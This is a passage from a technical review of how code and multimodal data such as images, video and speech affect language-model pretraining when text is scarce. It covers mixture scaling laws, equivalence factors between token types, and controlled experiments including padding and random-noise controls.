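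The improvement in arithmetic was larger and increased with the number of digits. The fitted score rose by about 9 points for one-digit numbers and 20 points for five-digit numbers. The arithmetic fits do not include the text-only controls, so some of the increase may come from longer training.

On general knowledge, the models trained with code did worse than the model without it, even though they were trained on just as much text. If more text would have raised the score, the average factor for this task is negative. The same applies to the tasks on imagined situations and related words, where the declines were smaller. Petty and colleagues suggest that a lower proportion of natural language weakens what the model has learned about language, even if the amount stays the same. Alternatively, a model with only 374 million parameters may be too small to learn both language and code well. On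 a fourth task, deciding whether an indirect answer means yes or no, scores fell when code replaced text but not when code was added to it.

The marginal factor is misleading for the passive-sentence task. Models trained on half code scored about 17 points below text-only models trained on the same total number of tokens, which is clear evidence against code for this task. But the text-only models also got worse as they trained on more text. Because code and text both had a negative effect, the factor, which is the ratio of the two effects, is positive. The fitted slopes are −0.263 for code and −0.193 for text, which would make a code token worth about 1.4 text tokens, although it does more damage. The factor is only meaningful on tasks where more text helps. The fitted lines are also rough. They should start at the same score, since both begin with the same model, but one starts at 78% and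 the other at 91%.

Petty and colleagues then tested whether the effects across BigBench could be due to chance by comparing the tasks' slopes with those obtained after randomly shuffling the shares of code. For multiple-choice tasks in the replacement runs, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and the quarter of tasks that benefited most did so by more than chance would predict (p = 0.006). The average slope did not differ significantly, although their discussion describes code as improving performance "in aggregate". The test supports a narrower conclusion, that the effect of code varies between tasks and that code clearly helps some of them. This is the strongest statistical evidence that no single factor for code holds across tasks.

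### What comparisons of existing models add

In an earlier study, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) found more benefit from code. They trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 100 gigabytes of largely Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python, and compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained only on text. The model trained with code did better on analogies (36.1% against 32.2%) and on questions from the Chinese legal examination (28.7% against 27.0%), and about the same on science questions. It also beat a 13-billion-parameter text-only model on all three tests.

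On logic questions, the model with code scored 40.90%, against 36.36% for the model without it. Those percentages correspond to 9 and 8 correct answers out of 22, and every other score reported for the test is also a multiple of 1/22, so the gain was probably a single question. On a reading task that required extracting an answer from a passage, the model with code did much worse, scoring 8.7 against 15.3 for overlap with the correct answer.

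The main weakness is that the two models differed in more than the code. Ma and colleagues assembled their own text from similar sources instead of using PanGu's, and their tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 130,000 entries, compared with PanGu's 40,000. Petty and colleagues add that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and PanGu on about 26.5 billion, and that the optimizer settings and part of the architecture differed. There was no text-only control trained on as many tokens as the model with code, so the additional training could account for gains of this size.

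In a larger observational study, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the size, architecture and training data of 92 openly available models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. For each of 12 benchmarks, they fitted a regression based on decision trees to predict scores from these features, then calculated how much each feature, including the share of code, raised or lowered the predictions. When code made up more than roughly 20% to 25% of the training data, predicted scores rose for programming but fell for several language benchmarks.

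Liu and colleagues conclude that 15% to 25% code is a good compromise between language and programming. For language inference alone, they estimate that the best share is only about 8%. To check both estimates, they trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixes and found the expected pattern. But they stopped training after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the planned schedule. They also measured loss on the test questions rather than accuracy, because differences in accuracy would have been too small to interpret.

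The regression can't establish that code caused the differences. Developers who include a lot of code usually want a model for programmers, and probably make other choices to suit that purpose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains few very large models and that popular data mixes have changed over time. The study is useful because it covers models far larger than those in the controlled experiments and still finds that language and programming benefit from different shares of code.

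### The best share and the largest harmless share

The published shares seem to contradict each other, but they answer different questions:

| Source | Target | Share of code | What the share means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Language inference | about 8% | Best result |
| Liu and colleagues | Language and programming | 15–25% | Best compromise |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Reasoning | 25% | Best result |
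| Petty and colleagues | Arithmetic | 40–50% | Best result |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Average of 19 tasks | 50% | No deterioration |

The first four rows are best shares, and the last concerns the break-even share. The two can be far apart. In Aryabumi and colleagues' results, reasoning was best at 25% code but held up to 75%. Going from 25% to 75% replaced another 100 billion text tokens with code tokens that were worth less on average. The first 50 billion code tokens had been worth more than the text they replaced, so the average factor over all 150 billion could still be close to 1.

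The 8% and 25% figures for language tasks do conflict, since both are estimates of the best share of code. Liu and colleagues present their range of 15% to 25% as a refinement of Aryabumi and colleagues' earlier 25%, but the range covers programming as well, while the earlier figure is for reasoning alone. The two teams also used different benchmarks and text, and very different amounts of training. The curve of performance against code share may also be quite flat near its peak, in which case small differences between runs would shift the apparent optimum a long way.

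The break-even share, s, matters more for the supply of text than the best share does, and it depends heavily on the target. From Aryabumi and colleagues' figures, s is about 0.75 for reasoning, so by the formula T/(1 − s) code could extend the supply fourfold. For world knowledge, s is below 0.25, so code would extend the supply by less than a third. A share of one half, which would double the supply, lies between the two.

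The average effect of code on reasoning and knowledge also depends on how it is calculated. At 25% code, reasoning rose by 3.4% and knowledge fell by 3.4%, so the average relative change is zero. But reasoning scores are around 50 points and knowledge scores around 10, so reasoning gained about 1.7 points while knowledge lost about 0.3, and the average score rose.

A developer who wants to keep a model's factual knowledge intact therefore can't replace much of its training text with code. For a developer who has run out of text, the more relevant runs are those in which Petty and colleagues added code without removing text. These suggest that, at least in small models, adding code greatly improves arithmetic but lowers general knowledge scores by a few points.

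### Why code might help

Researchers have proposed several properties of code that could improve a model's other abilities. A program stores values in variables and changes them, so predicting its next line may require the model to track their current values. A function may rely on a definition hundreds of lines earlier, which could teach the model to connect distant parts of a text. Code also follows strict syntax and spells out procedures one step at a time. The experiments that varied the share of code show that code as a whole causes the changes, but not which property is responsible.

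The evidence on state tracking comes from entity tracking, a task in which a model must follow changes described in a text, such as which box contains a book after someone has moved it twice. In 2024, Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster and Shubham Toshniwal reported that pre-training on code improves this ability. Petty and colleagues class this study with those that compare finished models. In many such comparisons, the code model is the ordinary model with additional training on code, so it has had more training overall. The result fits the idea that models learn about state from variables, but the improvement could also come from another property of code or from the longer training.

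Ma and colleagues proposed both long-range dependence and explicit steps as reasons that code might improve reasoning. In support, they discuss several programs from their training data and a diagram of how values pass between the variables of one function. These examples show that code has both properties, but not that the properties improve reasoning. In an experiment partly relevant to explicit steps, they gave their models the reasoning behind each answer along with the question, expecting a model trained on code to make better use of it. The advantage of the model trained on code grew from 0.1 to 1.5 points on science questions but shrank from 3.9 to 3.3 points on analogies.

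Petty and colleagues tested whether code improves strict form simply by teaching models to close brackets, since the formulas in the task need balanced brackets just as programs do. Code made almost no difference to how many formulas had balanced brackets. The gain came from assigning the right roles to the words, such as who ate and what was eaten, so the models learned something more abstract from code than punctuation.

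In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered the code itself. They collected 120,000 programming tasks with solutions in ten languages, then made versions that each damaged or rewrote one aspect of the code. Some versions had no spaces or line breaks, while others had meaningless variable names or misplaced comments. For other versions, a language model rewrote the solutions as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), as flowcharts, as numbered steps in English, or in an invented programming language. The team then fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version, running 3,331 experiments in total.

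Changes to the form of the code did more harm than changes to names, keywords and comments, especially in mathematics and programming. This counts against the idea that the benefit comes mainly from the English inside the code. However, the distinction is not clean, because the changes to form included both removing line breaks and completely rewriting the code as pseudocode or English. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as the original code, and sometimes better, except when the task was to write programs. The organisation of an algorithm thus seems to matter more than the exact syntax of a programming language.

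The numbered steps in English usually did worst. They preserved the order and logic of each program, so they should have kept most of the benefit if explicit procedures were the main reason code helps. The result suggests that steps are not enough without a compact, regular notation. Waheed and colleagues also found that versions with far fewer tokens often performed about as well as the full code. A code token's value therefore depends partly on how concisely the program is written, and comments or long variable names may lower it by adding tokens that contribute little.

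The choice of programming language had a smaller effect. Models fine-tuned on Python often did best on language tasks, while those fine-tuned on Java and Rust were often among the best at mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest this is because Python is closer to ordinary English and the other languages state more of their structure explicitly, but they did not test these explanations separately.

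All of these results come from fine-tuning, so they may not carry over to pre-training. At least some of the models had already been trained on a lot of code. Aryabumi and colleagues report that code made up 17% of the pre-training data for Llama 3, one of the model families used. A small additional dataset may mainly activate what such a model has already learned, which could explain why even code with misleading comments remained useful.

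Code's overall benefit for language tasks was also modest. Waheed and colleagues compared each original model with versions fine-tuned on code, on natural language or on an equal mix. One of the two versions fine-tuned on at least some code came first on 64% of the language tasks, compared with the 50% expected if all four models were equally good.

Strict form and explicit steps have therefore been tested directly, but only in fine-tuning. A comparable test of state tracking or long-range dependence would change that one property during pre-training and leave the rest of the code intact. For example, an experimenter could cut programs into short pieces, so that few definitions appear together with their uses, and check whether the gains in reasoning disappear. Sequences generated by simple rules allow a more radical test, because they have structure but no real-world content.

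## How the worth of a code token changes with scale and share

Most controlled experiments on code used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and tested only a few shares of code. Developers of much larger models can't afford to repeat these experiments at full size, so they need a formula that predicts results for untested sizes and shares. The formula also gives the marginal factor, which shows whether the next code token is still worth adding.

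### A scaling law for mixed data

A mixture law is a scaling law in which the loss also depends on the share of each kind of data. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed this one:

L(N, D, h) = E + 1/(Σ C_i · h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on one target, such as web text. N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of training tokens, and h_i is the share of those tokens that are of kind i. C_i reflects how much kind i helps with the target, and γ_i reflects how quickly that help levels off as the share grows. E, A, B, α and β have the same roles as in the Chinchilla formula. Each target needs its own fit, so a mix of text and code has one set of constants for the loss on text and another for the loss on code.

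Shukor and colleagues fitted the law to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 46 billion tokens from seven sources, including GitHub and the web collection C4. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.31% for C4 and 1.17% for GitHub. In a second version of the law, A and B also depend on the shares, which allows the best share to change with scale. Its errors were 0.34% and 2.51%. The simpler version, in which the best share is the same at every scale, did at least as well on both, but the test covered only four mixes at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion.

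To derive the marginal factor for a mix of text and code, let h be the share of code. One more code token increases the total amount of data, which lowers the loss, and also shifts the mix towards code. Two quantities describe these effects. R = βB/D^β is the benefit of more data of any kind, and G is the rate at which the second term of the law rises as h rises. Taking the derivatives with respect to code and text gives:

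Marginal factor = (R − (1 − h)·G)/(R + h·G)

G is zero at the best share of code, where the marginal factor is 1. Below that share, G is negative and a code token is worth more than a text token. The term A/N^α drops out, so under the simpler law the factor doesn't depend on model size.

An example with invented constants shows how the factor falls. Suppose that C is 3 for text and 1 for code, that γ is 0.5 for both, and that B and β have their values in the corrected Chinchilla formula. With 100 billion tokens in total, R is 0.072. G is zero at 10% code and 0.057 at 20%:

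Factor at 10% code = 0.072/0.072 = 1

Factor at 20% code = (0.072 − 0.8 · 0.057)/(0.072 + 0.2 · 0.057) ≈ 0.32

At 50% code the factor is about −0.10, which means that another code token raises the loss on text.

With the same constants but 10 trillion tokens, the factor at 20% code falls from 0.32 to about −1.3, because the benefit of more data shrinks while the harm from a higher code share stays the same. The formula assumes that this harm doesn't change with scale. That can't hold at every scale, since a large enough model trained on enough text should learn to predict text well however much code it was also trained on. If the harm shrank as fast as the benefit, the factor would stay at 0.32. The effect of scale therefore depends on which shrinks faster.

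The law is also unreliable at low shares. When γ is below 1, it gives the first code token an infinite value. Shukor and colleagues used only mixes with at least 10% of each kind of data, so they had no data to support the fit at, say, 2% code.

*RegMix* (2024) gives another reason for caution, because in models with 1 million parameters, the loss on a set of mathematics problems followed a simple curve against the share of such problems in the mix, but the loss on general web text did not. This is less of a problem for a law that includes the share of every kind of data, but the law of Shukor and colleagues still adds up a separate contribution from each kind, so it omits any benefit that arises only when two kinds occur together.

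In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) offer a theory of why the shares matter. They assume that the most common skills, such as basic grammar and logic, are the same across different kinds of data, while the rare ones differ. A model has room for a limited number of skills and learns the most frequent first. Raising the share of code makes rare programming skills more frequent in the data, so they take up room that rare text skills would otherwise have used. On this account, rare skills crowd each other out less in a larger model, but such a model is also more likely to have already learned the common skills from text. Dai and Zheng report that formulas based on the theory predict losses better than earlier mixture laws, with fewer constants. This is stronger evidence for the formulas than for the theory of separate skills behind them.

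### Text as a supplement to code

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code alone, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. The training data came from public GitHub repositories and the test sample from a private codebase. To find out how much data code needs, they then trained three further models with about equal compute:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss on code |
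|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The best of the three used 150 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 usual for text, although its advantage in loss was only 1.2%. Luo and colleagues attribute the higher ratio to the repetitiveness of code, because a model learns the common patterns early and then has to read many tokens to meet anything new. In their fit of the Chinchilla formula, the best number of tokens per parameter also triples with every hundredfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate for code, and a comparison at a single budget can't settle that disagreement.

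If code is this repetitive, a code token may also teach a model little about text. Luo and colleagues did not test this, since they measured loss only on code, and transfer from text to code can't be used to predict transfer in the other direction.

They did test whether text can make up for scarce code. They repeated all 117 runs with 30% text in the mix and again with 70%. They compared models that had read equal amounts of code, so the mixed models had read text in addition. At 31.6 million parameters, both mixes gave a lower loss on code than pure code did below about 40 code tokens per parameter, and the mix with 30% text kept its advantage up to nearly 300. At 173 million parameters, the advantage almost disappeared. At 0.94 billion, pure code was better at every amount of data, which implies a negative factor for text.

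The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for help. The smallest model tested had 0.2 billion parameters, so the curves for 31.6 and 173 million are extrapolations from the fitted formula, while the result for 0.94 billion is well within the tested range. The 0.94 billion result differs from the large gains Hernandez and colleagues measured when they trained on text before Python. However, their gains were largest with very little Python, and Luo and colleagues' runs began at 2 billion tokens.

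### How programming languages help one another

A mix labelled "code" contains many programming languages, and they are not equally useful to each other. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doubling a dataset of 64 billion tokens in one language. One model trained on the dataset twice, and another trained on it once along with 64 billion tokens of a second language. The researchers did this for all pairs of seven languages and measured the loss on the first language.

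For most programming languages, adding data from a second language worked better than repeating the original data for a second epoch. Java gained the most, with a loss about a fifth lower when paired with C#. Python was the exception, since pairing it with any language except Java raised its loss by roughly 1% to 3%. Adding Python data still helped the other languages. Hernandez and colleagues had likewise found that code in other languages was a poor substitute for Python.

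These are strong results for the other six languages, because a second epoch is hard to beat. If repeated code keeps nearly all its value in that epoch, as text did in Chai and Xiong's experiments, a partner language that beats repetition has a factor close to 1 or higher. But Yang and colleagues describe their corpus as containing equivalent programs in Python and the other languages. Ordinary repositories overlap much less, so transfer between languages may be weaker there. The size of the gains is also uncertain. The published table and text give different losses for the same pairs, and the formula for the gain has the wrong sign, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

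Yang and colleagues derive a mixture law from these results in which the benefit of pairing two languages is proportional to the product of their shares. That product is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90/10 split. A small amount of a related language would therefore add little in total, but more per token than an even split would.

### When text is scarce and other data are plentiful

None of these experiments reproduces a real shortage, in which a developer repeats scarce text and mixes it with plentiful data. Sedova and colleagues studied this case in over 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In most runs the scarce data were 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, French or Swahili, and the plentiful data were English. Other runs used mathematical web pages, scientific papers or Wikipedia as the scarce data. No run used code as the plentiful data.

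Let T be the number of unique tokens of scarce data, r the number of times the model reads them, and X the number of plentiful tokens. For a model of fixed size, the law is:

D_eff = X + τ · T · (1 + ρ(r)), with ρ(r) = r₁ · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ · w

The function ρ makes each further epoch count for less, at a rate set by r₁. Sedova and colleagues took it from earlier work on repeated text. If r₁ were 10, 20 epochs over 50 million tokens would count as 475 million tokens instead of a billion. The constant τ is the value of a fresh scarce token relative to a plentiful one, so D_eff here is measured in plentiful tokens. The last term is a penalty that grows with w, the share of training tokens that comes from the scarce data.

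Apart from the penalty, a plentiful token is worth 1/τ of a scarce token that the model trains on once. It is worth less as a substitute for newly collected text, because the model would train on that text many times too. In the example with 20 epochs, each new unique token would add 9.5τ to D_eff.

Sedova and colleagues found that loss on the scarce data was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 epochs, compared with the usual limit of about four when training on one source. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters. Since they trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, both shares amount to roughly 20 epochs. The best number of epochs rose with longer training and fell with larger models and larger German datasets.

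When there were about 60 billion German tokens, enough to train without repeating any, a higher share of German always gave a lower loss. English was therefore worth less than fresh German at every share, and it helped only when German was scarce.

The recommendation of 15 to 20 epochs doesn't apply to a developer who adds code to a large stock of text. In the example with 50 million German tokens, English tokens outnumbered unique German ones by about 180 to 1 for the smallest model and 1,000 to 1 for the larger one. A developer with ten times as much text as code has very little fresh data to put between repetitions of the text, so the limit on repeating it is probably much nearer to four epochs.

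The formula itself also fails for very large amounts of other data. Because X has no upper limit, the formula predicts that enough English would bring the loss on German to its minimum even if the model read almost no German. This contradicts the plateau that Seto and colleagues found.

### Teaching or slowing memorisation

Other data can lower the loss on repeated text in two ways. The model may learn something from the other data that also applies to the text, which is called transfer. Or the other data may only slow memorisation of the repeated text, in which case unrelated material could work just as well. Sedova and colleagues favour the second explanation, describing the plentiful data as a regulariser, meaning something that restrains overfitting. Jeha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about loss, but not about accuracy on questions.

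Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, tested a regulariser that contains no knowledge at all. They replaced 15% of the tokens that the model reads with random ones, while still training it to predict the correct next token. Noise of this kind pulls the model's predictions towards the overall frequency of each token. They trained models with 336 million parameters on small datasets for many epochs, about 22 in the cases below, and recorded both the lowest loss on held-out data and the loss at the end:

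| Training data | Reduction in final loss | Reduction in lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Korean web text | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Japanese web text | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| Korean speech transcripts | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Source code | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Random tokens thus greatly reduced the damage from excessive repetition but did little to improve the lowest loss reached during training. The differences in lowest loss for Korean web text and for code are within the noise. With only two epochs of web text, replacement raised the lowest loss by 0.06 on both the Korean and the Japanese data.

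A researcher who adds code to heavily repeated text and compares only final losses could therefore credit the code with a benefit that noise would also have provided. The comparison is fairer if the text-only model has well-tuned regularisation and its training stops at its lowest loss. Any advantage code still has is then more likely to come from transfer.

Still, the evidence for the rival reading is indirect. Shin and Kim corrupted the text itself rather than mixing in foreign documents, and their largest datasets held only 7.4 million tokens. On an artificial source, their models also reproduced more of the training data word for word with replacement than without it, so the noise reduced the harm that came with memorisation but did not prevent memorisation. A direct test would replace the code in a mix with the same number of meaningless tokens and measure how much of the benefit remains.

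Transfer must also play some part, at least in accuracy. In Seto and colleagues' German experiments, the quality of the English mattered a lot even though both English collections supplied plenty of fresh tokens.

### From small models to frontier models

Researchers can predict losses at larger scales quite well. Luo and colleagues' best formula came within about 1% of the measured loss for all three of their larger models. An equivalence factor is much harder to predict, because it depends on differences in loss that shrink as the data grow. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, 30% more text lowers the loss by only 0.003 at 15 trillion tokens. If the loss on text is around 2.5, the 0.31% error of Shukor and colleagues' law on C4 is about 0.008, more than twice the reduction a researcher would need to detect.

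Choosing a mix for a larger model is also difficult. Sedova and colleagues fitted a version of their law to German runs with up to 340 million parameters and used it to choose mixes for the 539-million-parameter model. The best mix would have reached the same loss as the typical choice with 58% fewer training tokens. For mathematics, the figure was 24%. Choosing mixes for frontier models this way requires extrapolating much further.

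Some of the harm that code does in small models probably shrinks with scale. Longpre and colleagues found less interference between languages in larger models, and Dai and Zheng's theory gives a reason for this, which is that a larger model has more room for the rare skills of both text and code. The drops in general knowledge that Petty and colleagues saw at 374 million parameters may therefore overstate the harm to frontier models.

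The benefits of code probably also shrink as the amount of text grows, because the model can learn more of what it could learn from code from the text instead. Trillions of text tokens already include many examples of the grammar and logic that text and code share. Any benefit from slower memorisation also matters less if the developer repeats the text only a few times. In Shin and Kim's experiments on Korean web text, random tokens removed 53% of the rise in loss from overfitting at 134 million parameters, but 35% at 336 million.

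The main evidence in the other direction comes from Hernandez and colleagues, who found that larger models transfer more from text to Python. However, their formula for this applies only when Python data is scarce, and it describes transfer to code.

No experiment described here measures how code changes the loss on text in a model with more than 10 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters, but tested them on code. For the loss on text, the factors measured in small models, both positive and negative, are probably farther from zero than they would be in frontier models. It is less clear whether the factors also shrink for tasks such as arithmetic, because code may teach something that is rare even in a very large stock of text.

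## Images, video and speech as training data for language

Code is already text, and its comments and names are often in English. Images and sound contain language only when words appear in a picture or someone speaks. A model could still learn things from them that help with language, such as how objects are arranged in a room, but a developer first has to convert them into a form that a language model can process.

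### How images and sound become tokens

A language model represents each text token as a vector, a list of numbers. A developer can add images to a sequence of text tokens in two ways. An image tokenizer can divide the image into a grid of patches and replace each patch with the closest entry in a fixed list, so that the model can predict these entries as it predicts text. The developer can instead feed in one vector per patch, without matching it to an entry in a fixed list.

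Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, converted images and speech into discrete tokens. Each image became 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, and a separate model assigned one of 2,000 codes to each fiftieth of a second of speech. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, represented images as vectors, typically 256 per image, and treated video as a series of images, one for each second.

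The token counts depend heavily on such choices. At 50 tokens per second, an hour of speech comes to 180,000 tokens. A person speaking 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in that hour, or about 11,000 text tokens, so the recording has about 16 times as many tokens as its transcript. An hour of video comes to about 920,000 tokens at one frame per second and 23 million at 25 frames per second, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

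Using fewer tokens can also lose more of the original. Aghajanyan and colleagues converted images into tokens and back, then measured how well a classifier recognised the contents. Its accuracy fell by 12 points with a tokenizer that produced 256 tokens per image, but by less than 2 points with their own, which produced 1,024. In a similar test of their speech tokens, a speech recogniser's error rate rose from 2.0% to 2.3% on one set of recordings and from 3.6% to 9.1% on another.

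Comparing a trillion image tokens with a trillion text tokens requires a measured conversion factor, which is valid only for the tokenizer used to measure it. Any estimate that expresses the world's images and video in text tokens, as Epoch AI's does, needs such a factor.

### A law for pairs of data types

Aghajanyan and colleagues ran over 250 experiments with seven types of data: text, code, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to each type alone. They then trained models on seven pairs, with half of the tokens from each type:

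- text and code
- text and speech
- text and captioned images
- code and speech
- code and captioned images
- code and molecules
- captioned images and transcribed speech

For a model with N parameters trained on D_i tokens of one type and D_j of the other, their law is:

L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)]/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D_i + D_j)^β

The term in square brackets, divided by two, is the average loss of two separate models of the same size, each trained on one type of data. C is the most that the loss could fall because of what the two types have in common. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the two types, which share one model's parameters and training. The constants in the last three terms are specific to the pair of data types.

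Joint training gives a lower average loss than separate training when C is larger than the sum of the two competition terms. Aghajanyan and colleagues call this synergy, and they call the point where C equals that sum the competition barrier. For speech and text, they calculated that reaching the barrier with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. They tested the prediction by training a 30-billion-parameter model, several times larger than any used to fit the law, on 50 billion tokens, and report that it crossed the barrier.

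This is an impressive extrapolation, but it shows little about the supply of text because the law predicts the average loss on both types of data. If joint training lowered the loss on speech by 0.05 and raised the loss on text by 0.02, the average would fall and the result would count as synergy, even though speech had a negative factor for text. The mixture laws for code avoid this problem because they predict the loss on each target separately. In these experiments, the average also hid stalls in training. It typically improved smoothly, but in one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the model's predictions of speech stopped improving for about 15,000 steps.

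The form of the law also favours the conclusion. Both competition terms shrink towards zero as the model and the data grow, so any pair with a positive C must eventually show synergy. The predicted barrier for speech and text is at only 1.6 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 or more, so the result comes from a model that was very large for its data. The caption of the relevant plot also probably states the success criterion backwards. It defines success as a ratio below 1 when the separate models' average loss is divided by the joint model's loss, but a better joint model would give a ratio above 1, and the abstract states that the joint model outperformed the separate ones.

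### Adding images and video to a fixed amount of text

Experiments published in 2026 measure the effect on text separately. Several report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 15, a change of 0.15 is a change of about 0.01 in the loss.

Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, trained a model on 520 billion tokens of web text and compared it with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. On held-out web text, adding video without any text gave a slightly lower perplexity than text alone, while adding captioned images gave the highest perplexity of all the mixes. A mix of video, captioned images and recordings of robots moving around was only slightly worse than text alone. On a second collection of text, less similar to the training data, all the mixes did somewhat worse than text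 alone.

The team attributes the harm to the captions rather than the pictures. Captions are short and descriptive, and learning to predict them may shift the model away from ordinary prose. The team compared three sources of captions and found that the two less similar to the web text did more harm. With only three sources, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it fits the neutral result for video, which had no captions.

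The small differences also changed sign with the model's design. At a training budget of 10^21 FLOP, a model trained on text and images had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model. With a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, the joint model had the higher perplexity, at 12.3 against 12.0 for text alone. Each gap is equivalent to about 0.02 in the loss.

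Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, ran an addition experiment at six model sizes. Every model trained on 250 billion text tokens, with 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens added. The multimodal data were captioned images and documents that alternate between text and pictures. The largest models used 3 billion parameters per token and had these scores, in percent:

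| Multimodal tokens added | Average of 16 text tests | Spatial questions in text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 38.1 |
| 25 billion | 45.5 | 39.3 |
| 50 billion | 45.2 | 36.6 |
| 75 billion | 46.0 | 42.1 |

The middle column gives scores at the end of training. The last column averages the final four checkpoints, because scores on that test jumped by several points from one checkpoint to the next.

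Wu and colleagues describe overall text performance as broadly comparable across the mixes, which is a fair reading. Taken literally, the averages would imply a large benefit. The last 50 billion text tokens raised the text-only model's average by 1.3 points, and adding 75 billion multimodal tokens raised it by about as much, which would make each multimodal token worth roughly 0.7 text tokens. But the same calculation gives 0.3 for 50 billion multimodal tokens and 1.1 for 25 billion, and variation this large mostly reflects noise in the tests.

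Their measurements of loss are steadier. They estimated how much total compute each mix needs to reach the same loss on text as text-only training. The increases were 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% for mixes with 10%, 20% and 30% as many multimodal as text tokens. The last mix therefore spends 1.169/1.3, or about 90%, of the original compute on text. If the model stays the same size, it needs 10% less text, and the average factor is:

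(1 − 0.899)/(0.3 · 0.899) ≈ 0.37

For the other two mixes, the factors are about 0.46 and 0.50. These conversions are optimistic. They compare the best combinations of model size and data for each mix and, according to the paper, don't guarantee the same loss at a fixed model size. The multimodal tokens also include captions and the text of whole documents, so part of the apparent value of images may come from the additional text.

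### Replacing the images with padding

The same group tested this possibility directly in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained pairs of models on identical text in the same order, again with 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. One model in each pair received the images. The other received a fixed vector with no content in place of each image vector, so the sequences had the same length. Only text tokens counted towards the loss, so neither model had to predict the images.

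The two models performed almost identically on ordinary text. Removing the images changed the loss by between −0.095% and +0.128%, with a mean of −0.006%. Average scores on 15 language tests were also close at every model size.

These percentages can be converted into a factor by assuming a loss of about 2.5. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that adding 75 billion text tokens to 250 billion would lower the loss by about 0.013. The mean difference between the models is about 0.00015 in favour of padding, which gives a factor of −0.01. The two most extreme measurements give −0.2 and 0.25. The conversion is rough because the formula describes other models and the measurements come from several stages of training, but it puts the contribution of the pictures close to zero.

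The factors of 0.37 to 0.50 from the earlier experiment therefore probably come from the text that accompanied the images. A developer who has run out of ordinary web pages may still gain from captions and illustrated documents, but could get the same gain by training on their text alone.

The images helped the models predict the text paired with them. Without images, the loss on that text was 3.4% higher at the smallest training budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. In the fitted trend, this advantage grows by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in compute. This does not show that the models became better at language, because a caption is easier to predict when the model is given the picture.

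### What plain colours and random noise do

*More Than Seeing* removed the content of the images, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, varied it from plain colours to natural photographs. Each model was trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of visual data, both to predict the text and to generate the images. The baseline model was trained on the same text alone.

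The last column of the table shows the changes as factors, calculated with the corrected Chinchilla formula. The calculation assumes a perplexity of 15, which is about what Tong and colleagues measured for a similar model with a training run of comparable length.

| Visual data | Change in text perplexity | Rough average factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 | 0.17 |
| Random noise | −0.183 | 0.14 |
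| Video | +0.052 | −0.04 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 | −0.05 |

The data with the least content helped most. The researchers' explanation is that training on two types of data always benefits both somewhat, but that complex images also take up model capacity that text could use, while simple images take up almost none.

Random noise contains no knowledge of the world, so such knowledge can't explain why adding noise lowers perplexity. The drop with noise is larger than 0.15. Without that comparison, a team that saw perplexity fall by 0.15 after adding photographs might have concluded that the model had learned about language from seeing the world. Claims that knowledge transfers from images or code to language therefore need a control with meaningless tokens. Perplexity was 0.26 higher with photographs than with noise, and 0.24 higher with video than with noise.

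The longer training run alone did not cause the improvement. In a control where the model processed the visual data but its errors on them did not count towards the loss, the result was close to the text-only baseline. The improvement is also unlikely to come from limiting the damage from repeated text, which is how Shin and Kim's random tokens worked, because the text came from a collection large enough to supply Tong and colleagues with 520 billion tokens.

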